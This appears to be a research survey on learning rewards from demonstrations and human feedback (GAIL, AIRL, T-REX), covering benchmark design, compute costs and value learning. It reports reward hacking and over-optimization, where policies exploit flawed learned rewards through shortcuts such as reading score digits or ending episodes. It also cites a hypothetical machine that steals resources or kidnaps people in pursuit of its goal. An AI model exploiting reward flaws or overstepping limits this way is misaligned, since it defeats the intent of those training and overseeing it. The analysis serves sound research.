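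In principle, a policy can exploit even a small error in a reward model. A policy's expected return is linear in its occupancy measure, as in the derivation of GAIL. So if two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a theorem of this kind about the set of all stochastic policies. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a change.

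A better optimizer may be more likely to find a flaw in the reward. "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" reports that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more, reaching a higher measured reward but a lower true one. Gao and colleagues found little difference in this kind of exploitation between policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

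Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Performance, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimization in reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and selection among several answers. Its proposed explanation is that a reward model compresses a rich human objective into a simpler one, and strong optimization pushes the policy into whatever the simpler objective leaves out. This hypothesis fits the frozen Atari models, but it would also fit almost any failure of a learned reward.

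Researchers have also pursued one of the agenda's remedies, estimating uncertainty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such estimates, often from several reward models trained together, as a practical way to reduce over-optimization. Like Bayesian REX, this method cannot detect a mistake that all the candidate rewards share.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether these are engineering problems. Leike and colleagues call the challenges concrete and technical, and expect targeted research to make progress on them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the opposing view of Casper and others, who treat sparse feedback and inconsistent, non-expert judges as fundamental limitations. The Atari results support the defenders in one respect, since continuing feedback corrected the reward model's errors. But the judges in that work could see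 what had gone wrong in a 1.7-second clip.

### Help for human judges

For harder tasks, the agenda depends on assistants that improve human judgment. Leike later coauthored an early test of this idea, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted in misleading summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they may have had relevant knowledge that they left out, so evaluators could not use it.

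Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, and half also got guidance from the model on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

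Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the success could have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it offers little hope for supervising a model that knows more than its judges.

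Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a limited benefit from combining human and AI judgments. At Google DeepMind, they had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The AI system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of the human raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, the raters were more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving them search results and quotations that the AI system had found raised it to 91.3%.

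Raters who also saw the AI system's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the system had got wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more experience, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% (measured individually, without a vote), and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

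These studies don't refute the second assumption, because most of their questions had two possible answers, and Leike and colleagues expected evaluation to be hard in such cases. But evaluating a research paper or a novel also involves many small factual judgments, and an assistant's confident mistake could mislead the user on any of them. Recursive reward modeling would have to keep such mistakes out of the next agent's training. None of these experiments trained a second agent on the assisted judgments, so they didn't test whether errors accumulate.

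### Whose intentions count

Leike and colleagues say that carrying out the agenda isn't guaranteed to produce aligned agents, and that its purpose is to identify the research that would show whether reward modeling can work for more capable systems. They aim for enough trust in an agent to be confident that new systems are better aligned than current ones, rather than for complete trust.

The agenda covers one agent and one user. It leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. Leike and colleagues say these questions are obviously important, and claim that their approach is compatible with any answers to them as long as people can provide enough feedback.

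Even in the Atari experiments, the contractors and researchers had different goals. The contractors who judged Montezuma's Revenge wanted the character to survive, while Ibarz and colleagues wanted a high score. The agent learned to play cautiously from the contractors' judgments, and the researchers recorded this as a failure.

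## What the environments and their designers supplied

The designers of these experiments chose the simulator, the demonstrators, the inputs to each network and the rules for ending an episode, even though nobody wrote a reward for the learner. Some of these choices set up a test of the method and gave the learner no information about the task. Others kept a network from succeeding by a shortcut, and a few supplied hints that the learner would otherwise have had to get from the demonstrations. Learning a reward saves less work than it seems to if designers have already supplied the same knowledge in another way.

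### Building a test

Fu and colleagues trained each expert on the true reward, recorded its behavior and then withheld that reward from AIRL, to simulate the position of someone who wants to use reinforcement learning without designing a reward by hand. This setup lets researchers score the result exactly without leaking anything to the learner. But it also guarantees that some reward explains the behavior well and that reinforcement learning can optimize that reward in the simulator, neither of which is guaranteed when the demonstrator is a person scrambling an egg.

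The designers of the transfer tests also decided what would stay the same. In the maze, the wall moved but the goal did not, so a reward for being near certain coordinates would still have worked. The ant lost the use of two legs, but "forward" was still the same direction. These choices fit AIRL's claim, which concerns only changes in the dynamics. However, the tests cannot distinguish a reward for reaching the target from a reward for reaching one particular spot, because the two differ only when the target moves. Fu and colleagues compare their other benchmarks, where nothing changes between training and evaluation, to "testing on the training set."

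GAIL's large lead over behavioral cloning on four expert trajectories depends partly on how Ho and Ermon prepared the data. They kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each trajectory. Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied this setup in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* by keeping every twentieth step, explain that it is meant to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the trajectories are complete. Thinning the recordings is a reasonable way to study scarce data, but someone who records a demonstration on a real robot normally gets every step.

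### Keeping the reward network from reading the score

T-REX's demonstrations were ranked by game score, which Atari games display on the screen. A reward network that saw the score could have ordered the demonstrations by reading it or, as Brown and colleagues mention, merely by counting its digits. They covered the score and the number of remaining lives in every game.

In Breakout, for instance, the best demonstration scored 32. A network that had learned only to prefer two-digit scores to one-digit scores would separate some of the demonstrations correctly, but it would give the same reward for a score of 33 as for 99. Above 99, the display would be unlike any in its training data. A network that could read the numbers properly would be less harmful, since it would have recovered something close to the game's own reward. The agent might then have played well, but the experiment would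 not have shown whether a network can infer a goal from play.

Four games had further displays that could give away a player's progress:

| Game | Hidden in addition to score and lives |
| --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | Sector number and number of enemy ships left |
| Enduro | Lower half of the dashboard, including the car's position in the race |
| Hero | Power level and inventory |
| Seaquest | Number of divers found and oxygen meter |

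Someone had to study each game to draw up this list, so the masks contain knowledge of the task. But they only remove information from the reward network's input, and some of it was useful. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and with the oxygen meter masked, the network cannot learn that a low reading is bad. Tien and colleagues later found that hiding a relevant input can ruin a learned reward, so the masks may have made it harder for T-REX to learn a good one.

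The masking in Enduro left the odometer visible. Brown and colleagues covered small patches of the screen one at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. The Enduro network responded to the player's car, the sides of the road, the car being overtaken and the odometer. The odometer reading rises as the car drives farther, so it offers much the same shortcut as a score. The attention maps don't show how much of T-REX's success in Enduro depended on the odometer. Retraining the network with the odometer covered would have answered that question.

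Enduro was also an exception in the length of play that T-REX compared. In the other games, it compared snippets of 50 to 100 observations, but in Enduro an agent trained this way scored no points. Brown and colleagues switched to comparing whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame. They had access to the true score, so they could see that the snippets had failed. Without it, a user would have had to watch the trained agent drive and guess whether the reward or the reinforcement learning was to blame.

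### Hints about the task

On the simulated robots, T-REX's agents received the learned reward plus OpenAI Gym's penalty on joint torques, which Brown and colleagues call a standard safety prior for robots. They checked that a policy trained on the penalty alone doesn't move forward, so the agents must have learned to run from the demonstrations. The penalty discourages large torques, which the learned reward can't do directly because its network scores states without taking actions as input.

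The pairing of Atari snippets was a much stronger hint. Except in Enduro, the snippet from the better playthrough never started earlier than the snippet from the worse one. If both playthroughs have the same length, the worse one's snippet starts at a random point, and the better one's starts at a random point after that, then on average the snippets start halfway and three quarters of the way through, respectively.

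Under this rule, a reward that rises with elapsed time orders every pair correctly regardless of the ranking, except pairs whose members start at the same time. The network isn't given the elapsed time, but in Breakout it can estimate it from the missing bricks. Brown and colleagues found that the rule worked better than random pairing.

This might explain why a poor crowd ranking was enough for T-REX in Beam Rider but not in Enduro, since T-REX used the pairing rule only in Beam Rider. A reward based on elapsed time fits wrong labels as easily as right ones, and in Beam Rider it would still have encouraged the agent to survive and advance. The games also differ in other ways, so two results aren't enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

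The assumption that later states in a demonstration are better suits games in which getting further means doing better. It doesn't suit a robot that has to hold a tray steady, because nothing relevant should change from start to finish. The learned reward could instead rise with irrelevant changes, such as the room getting darker or the battery draining.

### What the end of an episode gives away

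Gym ends an episode of Hopper, Walker, Ant or Humanoid when the robot falls over. The learner then receives nothing, which amounts to a reward of zero at every later step. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that, because of this zero, the agent learns to stay alive if the learned rewards are always positive and to end the episode if they are always negative.

In AIRL's notation, D is the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. GAIL's reward is then −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another common choice, log D, is never positive. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign, but it is negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the learner and D is small. At D = 0.1 the reward is −2.2 per step, and the learner may find it easier to end the episode than to imitate the demonstrator.

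Negative rewards can lead reinforcement learning to favor a robot that falls early over one that imitates perfectly. If the robot should walk for 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, a perfect imitator has D = 0.5 throughout, so under log D it receives −0.69 at each step and its return is about −69. A robot that falls after 10 steps, with D = 0.1 at each of them, has a higher return of about −22.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with a task that has three states. The demonstrator goes from A to B and from B to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner can also step back from B to A. Suppose it currently makes one such detour, A–B–A–B–goal. Half of its moves are then from A to B, as are half of the demonstrator's, so D is 0.5 for that move. For the move to the goal D is 2/3, and for the step back, which the demonstrator never makes, it is 0. GAIL's rewards for the three moves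 are 0.693, 1.099 and 0, and the returns are

direct route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The discriminator correctly classifies the step back as the learner's, but the detour still earns more reward than the direct route because the learner collects the reward for moving from A to B twice. Even if the learner already behaved like the demonstrator, so that D was 0.5 for both of the demonstrator's moves, the detour would earn 2.05 and the direct route 1.38.

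The fix treats the end of an episode as a state of its own, which then repeats forever. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 in all others, and the discriminator learns to classify the state like any other, using recordings of the demonstrator and the learner. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 there too, so a learner that reaches the goal continues to receive 0.693 per step. The direct route now has a return of 0.693 / (1 − 0.99) = 69.3, higher than the detour's 68.6, because the detour receives no reward on the step back. If the demonstrator never falls, the ended state appears only in the learner's data, and a learner that falls receives almost no reward from then on.

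The effect is large in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5, which GAIL's formula turns into a constant positive reward. The agent reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioral cloning without any demonstrations. The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, despite 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. With the fix, the arm learned these tasks.

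Some of GAIL's success on robots that can fall therefore probably came from the sign of its reward. The sign cannot explain all of GAIL's success, since GAIL also matched the expert on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, confirmed the bias on five tasks with episodes of varying length. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives without the fix, but lost that advantage with it.

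### Adversarial reward learning on video games

Brown and colleagues cite Tucker, Gleave and Russell's *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* as evidence that earlier methods fail on Atari "even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive parameter tuning." Tucker, Gleave and Russell do not claim to have tuned extensively, and they leave some of the tuning to later work. They recorded eight trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, then made the fewest changes that would let AIRL run on a video game: they used convolutional networks for the images, allowed discrete actions and replaced TRPO with PPO. This baseline never did better than random play on Atari.

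To try to stabilize training, Tucker, Gleave and Russell then gave the discriminator several batches of the learner's recent behavior instead of only the latest 1,024 steps. Fu and colleagues describe a similar mixture, although Tucker and colleagues write that the original AIRL code used only the latest batch. They also rescaled the learned reward after each discriminator update to keep its average and spread constant. Otherwise, the policy's estimates of how good each state is would be based on an outdated reward.

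Their last change was to compress each frame with an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Standard autoencoders often left out the ball, which covers only a few pixels. Because these games use few colors, the new autoencoder assigned each pixel to one of a few object types. This design uses knowledge of how Atari games look, but not of their rewards.

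The best versions came close to the expert in Catcher, a simple non-Atari game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, although results varied widely between runs. The larger batches produced most of the improvement, and the autoencoder produced none. In Enduro, the baseline scored zero and the improved versions scored some points, while the expert scored over 400. The agents had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but still ran into other cars.

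Tucker, Gleave and Russell suspected that the discriminator was memorizing the demonstrations, so they tested it on new trajectories from the same expert. A discriminator that cannot distinguish the expert from the learner should classify about half of these as the learner's. With small batches, it classified far more than half as the learner's. Larger batches sharply reduced this overfitting, as did the autoencoder on Enduro.

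This is weak evidence that adversarial reward learning cannot work on Atari, because it comes from one game and a system that was still improving. But it does show that AIRL needed a lot of engineering before it could learn anything from images.

### Half a million trained agents

Orsini and colleagues at Google varied more than 50 design choices in adversarial imitation and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. The tasks used five of Gym's walking and running robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

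Rescaling each input to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often mattered more than the form of the reward or the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm, though it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Without regularization, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. AIRL's shaping term made little difference to imitation, although Orsini and colleagues note that its purpose was transfer, which they didn't test.

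Some researchers used the true reward to compare settings. This is sensible for a study of algorithms, but someone who has only demonstrations cannot tune a method this way. Fu and colleagues also chose their settings by grid search, which requires some kind of score. A benchmark's true reward can therefore influence a result even when the learner never receives it.

Orsini and colleagues had recordings of both people and trained policies performing the door and hammer tasks, and the best algorithm depended on which they used. With demonstrations from trained policies, AIRL's reward function worked best, and giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped on most tasks. With human demonstrations, GAIL's reward function worked better, and it was better to give the discriminator only the states. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularization also helped with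 human demonstrations, which suggests that a discriminator can easily come to rely on a person's quirks.

People pause to think, so the most frequent action in a given state may be to do nothing. The demonstrators in these recordings also decided when they had finished, whereas the agent always had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it could not match their behavior perfectly even in principle. Their goals may also have differed from what the simulator rewarded. The door task gives the highest reward when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly earlier and consider the job done.

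Orsini and colleagues conclude that simulated demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, but they caution that they tested only two environments, too few for a general conclusion. If they are right, the comparisons between GAIL and AIRL in the original papers may not hold for human demonstrations, because those papers used only demonstrations from trained policies. T-REX has somewhat better support on this point, since Brown and colleagues also tested it on recordings of novice players.

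### Access to the simulators

Much of this work relied on existing tools. Gym supplied the starting positions, the rules for ending an episode, the torque penalties and the true rewards used for scoring. Brown and colleagues created demonstrators and trained agents using PPO with its default settings from OpenAI Baselines, a free collection of reinforcement-learning programs. Researchers could run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a free interface to an open-source emulator.

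MuJoCo was the exception because its developer, Roboti, sold licenses, although students could get one for free. Between 2016 and 2019, most people outside universities therefore had to pay before they could reproduce the robot experiments. PyBullet was a free alternative, and Kostrikov and colleagues used it for their robot-arm tasks. However, robots move differently in different simulators, so PyBullet scores are not comparable with published MuJoCo scores. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021, made it free for everyone, and released the source code in 2022.

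### What the benchmarks miss

Shared tools encouraged researchers to test on the same few tasks, some of which require very little of an agent. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, sampled 100,000 starting states from common benchmarks and found most of them close to those in the training data. In MountainCar, the task with the underpowered car, they recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The replays averaged −104.9, better than the −110 needed to count as solving the task.

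On Hopper they tried a policy that finds the recorded state closest to the current one and copies the expert's action. It scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert. This policy has no representation of a goal, so an expert-level score on Hopper is no evidence that a method has learned one. The criticism applies mainly to tests of imitation. Copying recorded actions would not have taken AIRL's agent around the moved wall, and there is no reason to expect it to outperform the demonstrator as T-REX did.

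Gavenski and Rodrigues also object that Atari agents face the same conditions in training and testing. Their alternative, Labyrinth, generates small mazes and uses separate sets for training and testing. On five-by-five mazes, GAIL reached the goal in 61% of the training mazes but only 3% of the test mazes, and behavioral cloning reached it in 37% and 2%.

These figures probably make imitation look worse than it is. With a larger network and longer training, cloning solved all the training mazes and 53% of the test mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues describe GAIL as not interacting with the environment during training, but Ho and Ermon's algorithm does, so the reported GAIL result may not represent the original. Labyrinth also tests only whether a policy can solve a new maze, not whether a learned reward would still be correct there, which is the question AIRL raised.

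Results are hard to compare even on shared tasks. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a lack of standard evaluation. On HalfCheetah, for example, the expert's average return was 4,463 in Ho and Ermon's experiments and 1,811 in Fu and colleagues' experiments, while Brown and colleagues measured how far the robot ran.

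## Compute, simulation steps and hardware

Training one agent with GAIL, AIRL or T-REX took little compute by the standards of the time. Most of the computation went into training many other agents with different random seeds, settings and methods. Researchers published few figures on compute use, but they gave enough step counts for a rough estimate.

### Where the computation went

Researchers may need compute to train a simulated expert, fit a reward network to its recordings, train a policy on the learned reward, and repeat parts of this for tuning and comparison. If humans provide the demonstrations, their time replaces the compute used to train the expert.

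Ho and Ermon trained GAIL's Hopper policy for 500 iterations of 50,000 environment steps each, or 25 million steps. HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant also took 25 million each. Reacher took 10 million, Humanoid 75 million and each of the three small classic tasks 1.5 million. Training one policy for each of the nine tasks therefore took about 190 million steps. Ho and Ermon report that training the experts on the true cost took a comparable number.

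Fitting the discriminator added little computation. Each iteration took one discriminator gradient step, for a total of 500 in a Hopper run. The discriminator has two hidden layers of 100 units, with about 12,000 weights for Hopper and 50,000 for Humanoid, which is small enough to train on an ordinary laptop.

Ho and Ermon's published scores required 372 training runs and about 2.9 billion simulation steps, counting every dataset size, entropy setting, repeated run and apprenticeship-learning baseline. That is 15 times as many steps as training one GAIL policy per task. The total excludes the experts and any tuning runs.

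The T-REX demonstrators took very little compute to train because they were meant to perform poorly. Brown and colleagues trained each robot demonstrator for only 64,000 steps, in 500 updates of 128 steps. For most Atari games, they stopped training after about 600 updates. If each of their nine parallel workers also contributed 128 steps per update, that comes to about 700,000 steps.

Fitting T-REX's Atari reward took 30,000 updates. If each update used one pair of snippets, the network processed about 4.5 million observations. The policy then trained for 50 million frames, so policy training accounted for most of a single run.

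Fu and colleagues don't state how many iterations AIRL ran, so their total is unknown. At five runs per reported average, their two sets of continuous-control results would have required about 180 training runs, including those for agents retrained in the changed environments. Their grid search required additional runs. Trying three values for each of three settings, for example, would mean training 27 agents, without any repeat runs.

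### What the researchers reported

| | GAIL | AIRL | T-REX | DeepMind's agenda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layers | Two of 100 units | Policy: two of 32 units | Robot reward: three of 256 units; Atari reward: four convolutional layers and one of 64 units | No experiments |
| Steps per policy update | 5,000 or 50,000 | 2,000 for the pendulum, 10,000 for three robots | Not reported for the final policies | – |
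| Steps per policy | 1.5 to 75 million | Not reported | Atari: 50 million frames; robots: not reported | – |
| Runs per result | Seven on four tasks, apparently one on the rest | Five | Robots: five; Atari: best of three | – |
| Hardware | Not reported | Not reported | NVIDIA TITAN V graphics card, nine parallel workers | – |
| Training time | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | – |

Behavioral cloning from observation, which scored low in the comparison with T-REX, needed only 20,000 steps of random practice. The comparison therefore doesn't control for the amount of practice.

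### From frames to hours

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues used a virtual machine with 16 processors and one NVIDIA K80 graphics card. Training took about a day and cost about $25. They estimated the contractors' labor at about $36, for roughly five hours at the US minimum wage. The contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

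To estimate T-REX's cost roughly, suppose that each of its Atari policies also took a day to train, or about 580 frames per second for fifty million frames. Brown and colleagues report results from 63 such policies: 24 trained with the true rankings, 24 with the crowd's rankings and 15 with the novices' recordings. Training them one after another on a single card would take 63 days and cost about $1,600 at the price Christiano and colleagues paid.

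The estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed. Training the 63 policies would take 36 days at 1,000 frames per second and 122 days at 300. The TITAN V is faster than the K80, but the game emulator runs on the CPU, so a better graphics card speeds up only part of the work. The estimate also leaves out the GAIL and cloning agents and any failed attempts. Even ten times the estimated cost would be $16,000, which is a lot for a student but not for a funded laboratory.

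### The largest training runs of the time

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the computation used for well-known AI results grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. OpenAI first described this as a doubling every 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Doubling every 18 months, the usual figure for computer chips, would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

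OpenAI chose results that had used a lot of computation for their time, so the trend doesn't describe ordinary research. T-REX shows how far ordinary research was from those results. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with about a tenth of the TITAN V's peak speed, which is equivalent to roughly one day on a TITAN V.

If training a T-REX policy took a day and used the GPU about as efficiently as AlexNet's training did, it needed about as much computation as AlexNet had seven years earlier. AlphaGo Zero needed about 300,000 times as much. All 63 T-REX policies together would have needed about 1/5,000 of AlphaGo Zero's computation, and probably less, because the GPU would often have been idle while the emulator ran.

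### Fewer steps in the environment

Running 25 million steps is manageable in a simulator but much harder on a real robot, which at 20 actions per second would have to operate for more than 14 days without a break. On some tasks, GAIL needed only about 200 recorded expert actions, so the robot would take more than 100,000 practice steps for each recorded action.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov and colleagues call the number of steps GAIL needs intractable for many real-world applications. In one of their examples, replacing TRPO with PPO reduced the number from 25 million to about 10 million, which is still almost six days of robot time. Their own method, discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), gave a larger reduction by reusing data. GAIL discards its recorded steps after each update, while DAC stores them in a replay buffer and repeatedly trains on random samples from it.

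The buffer also contains steps from earlier policies, so DAC's discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far instead of the current one. In principle, giving more weight to the steps that the current policy is more likely to produce would correct for this. The weights are hard to estimate and could make training unstable, so Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the method still worked well. Whenever the policy trained on a stored step, they recalculated its reward with the latest discriminator.

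They report an average tenfold reduction in steps. They also mention a reduction "by many orders of magnitude" in their introduction, but the tenfold figure is more specific and easier to believe. It would cut 25 million steps to 2.5 million, or about a day and a half of robot time.

Blondé and Kalousis (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, independently developed a similar method, SAM. They compared it with GAIL on five tasks, from balancing a pendulum to walking, with four random seeds each. SAM reached the expert's performance in one or two orders of magnitude fewer steps than GAIL. On some tasks, including Reacher, GAIL sometimes never reached that performance.

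SAM's policy outputs a single action for each state instead of probabilities, so training can use the discriminator's gradient directly to change the action. Blondé and Kalousis tried adding this gradient to the usual estimate of long-term value, but performance got worse. The gradient makes the immediate action more like the expert's without accounting for what happens afterwards.

SAM needs fewer environment steps than GAIL, but it does more computation per step, and Blondé and Kalousis say that it generally takes longer in wall-clock time. They consider this worthwhile for robots and self-driving cars, where practice is expensive and can be dangerous, though it may not be for someone working only in simulation.

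These methods also changed which part of an experiment took the most simulation steps. Blondé and Kalousis trained each simulated expert for 10 million steps. An imitator that needs a tenth of GAIL's 25 million steps trains for 2.5 million, a quarter as many as its expert. When the demonstrators are human, no expert has to be trained.

### Simulators on graphics cards

The robot experiments of 2016 to 2019 ran MuJoCo on CPUs. Newer simulators run on GPUs and simulate thousands of robots at once. NVIDIA released Isaac Gym, one of the best known, in 2021. MJX, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs and similar chips, followed in 2023. MuJoCo Playground, a collection of robot tasks built on MJX, appeared in 2025 and lets researchers train many policies in minutes on a single GPU.

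Faster simulation could greatly shorten an experiment like GAIL's. Suppose an older setup ran 1,000 steps per second and a newer one runs 100,000. These figures are illustrative, and actual speeds vary widely with the robot and the hardware. A 25-million-step run would then take about four minutes instead of seven hours, and the 2.9 billion steps behind Ho and Ermon's results would take eight hours instead of 33 days.

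Fast simulation makes saving simulation steps less important, so a researcher can use a simple method that discards its data and train many more agents with different seeds. But it doesn't speed up real robots or reduce the time people spend giving demonstrations or comparing videos.

### Whether compute was a barrier

Researchers outside large companies could apparently afford the computation, since companies did not produce most of this work. Ho and Ermon worked at Stanford, with support from the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research and a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Fu and colleagues worked at Berkeley on NSF grants. Three of T-REX's four authors were at the University of Texas at Austin, in a laboratory funded by the NSF and the Office of Naval Research, and the fourth was at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company. Blondé and Kalousis worked in Geneva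 on Swiss and European grants, one of which was for modeling how motor impairments affect walking.

These are ordinary sources of academic funding, and the estimates above suggest the computation was affordable. But university researchers also had advice and industry connections that funding alone doesn't provide. Ho and Ermon thank John Schulman, first author on the TRPO paper, for assistance and advice. Kostrikov, of New York University, developed DAC during an internship at Google Brain. Sergey Levine coauthored both the AIRL paper, at Berkeley, and the DAC paper, at Google Brain.

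Expertise mattered because the methods were hard to get working. Blondé and Kalousis call both adversarial training and the type of reinforcement learning they used notoriously unstable. To make SAM reliable, they penalized steep changes in the discriminator's output, rescaled the activations inside the policy network and corrected for changes in the size of the learned reward. They also tried a popular method for choosing which stored steps to replay, but it prevented the agent from learning consistently. An inexperienced newcomer with the same graphics card might have spent months on such problems. Tuning on Atari was similarly difficult.

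Computation may have limited the quality of the evidence more than it limited who could do the research. If Ho and Ermon had repeated their locomotion runs seven times, as they did on tasks that needed less computation, their total would have risen from 2.9 billion steps to about 14 billion. They don't explain why they repeated the locomotion runs fewer times, but the computation required is a likely reason.

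With a larger budget, Orsini and colleagues at Google trained 500,000 agents to test dozens of design choices. Even if each agent had needed only one hour on one processor, training them all on a single processor would have taken 57 years. A small university group could invent a new adversarial method, but it couldn't run tests on that scale.

The published papers contain little evidence about researchers deterred by the cost of hardware, since anyone who couldn't afford the experiments had nothing to publish. Kostrikov et al. and Blondé and Kalousis criticize the number of environment steps because it rules out training on real robots, and they don't mention the price of computers. Accounts from researchers who gave up for lack of hardware would be better evidence, but these papers contain none.

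It is also unclear whether the university groups count as safety researchers. Fu and colleagues and Brown and colleagues mention unintended behavior from badly designed rewards, but they present their work mainly as a way to train agents without writing a reward. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, connect their work directly to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. Ibarz and colleagues also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

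An outside group could have afforded $25 for an Atari run. Christiano and colleagues also kept reinforcement-learning tuning to a minimum, using settings that already worked for ordinary tasks and adjusting only TRPO's entropy bonus. Their employers' main advantage was probably being able to pay experienced people to work on the problem full-time.

Cost is a more convincing barrier to research on the most capable systems, which DeepMind's agenda is ultimately meant to align. In a guest post on AI Impacts, Carey (2018) warned that the largest experiments would quickly become unaffordable if they kept growing at the rate OpenAI had measured. That growth then paused, and AlphaGo Zero remained the largest known training run until 2021.

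An experiment requiring about 300,000 times the computation of one T-REX policy was already far beyond a university budget. At $25 per policy, it would have cost $7.5 million. The true price would have been higher, because the $25 was for a day on the slower K80.

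## From imitation to value learning

A very capable machine with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in that goal forbids it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses this example to ask how one could build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. A machine could work out exactly what its operators meant and still pursue the goal they had programmed, just as people know that evolution made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Value learning therefore means both inferring what a person wants and building an agent that acts on it.

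Recovering a game's score is easier than learning what a person wants, because researchers can check the learned reward against the true score, but they have no comparable record of a person's wants.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 study on learning from human comparisons, describes two extremes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner infers what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. In the meantime, it might do things the person would never have thought of. A narrow value learner infers the smaller goals behind the person's current activity, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes, but only those the person would recognize as mistakes.

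Imitation requires neither kind of inference. An imitator that watches a programmer fix a bug learns to reproduce the keystrokes, including the wrong turns. A narrow value learner could fix the bug in a different way, and it would know that the programmer doesn't want new bugs. (Usage varies, and some writers count imitation as the simplest form of narrow value learning.)

Rohin Shah, who compiled a sequence of posts on value learning in 2018 and 2019, also distinguishes imitation from ambitious value learning by how well the resulting system can perform. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, he notes that much work on IRL aims at imitation, which at best matches the person's performance. Ambitious value learning looks for a utility function (a score for outcomes) that captures what people care about. A more capable system could use that function to do better for people than they could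 do for themselves.

Christiano considers the ambitious version very hard. It requires answers to questions that people answer uncertainly and inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that there is always a single fact about what someone wants. The narrow version is more tractable but may seem too weak, since a clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people do.

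He nevertheless expects narrow value learning to achieve more than it first appears to. People's smaller goals include staying in control of the AI systems they use and finding out what they themselves want. A machine could use its full abilities to serve these goals without knowing what is ultimately good. It could also help someone deliberate with fewer errors, and that person's conclusions could then define their values.

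### People act roughly on their values

The case for using IRL to learn human values depends on four claims: that people act roughly according to their values, that a learner can model their mistakes, that the inferred reward remains valid in new situations, and that an agent can safely optimize it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out that social networks already use people's past choices to select the posts and advertisements they see. Such systems would be useless if choices carried no information about preferences. Russell's original proposal for IRL also relied on this link between choices and preferences.

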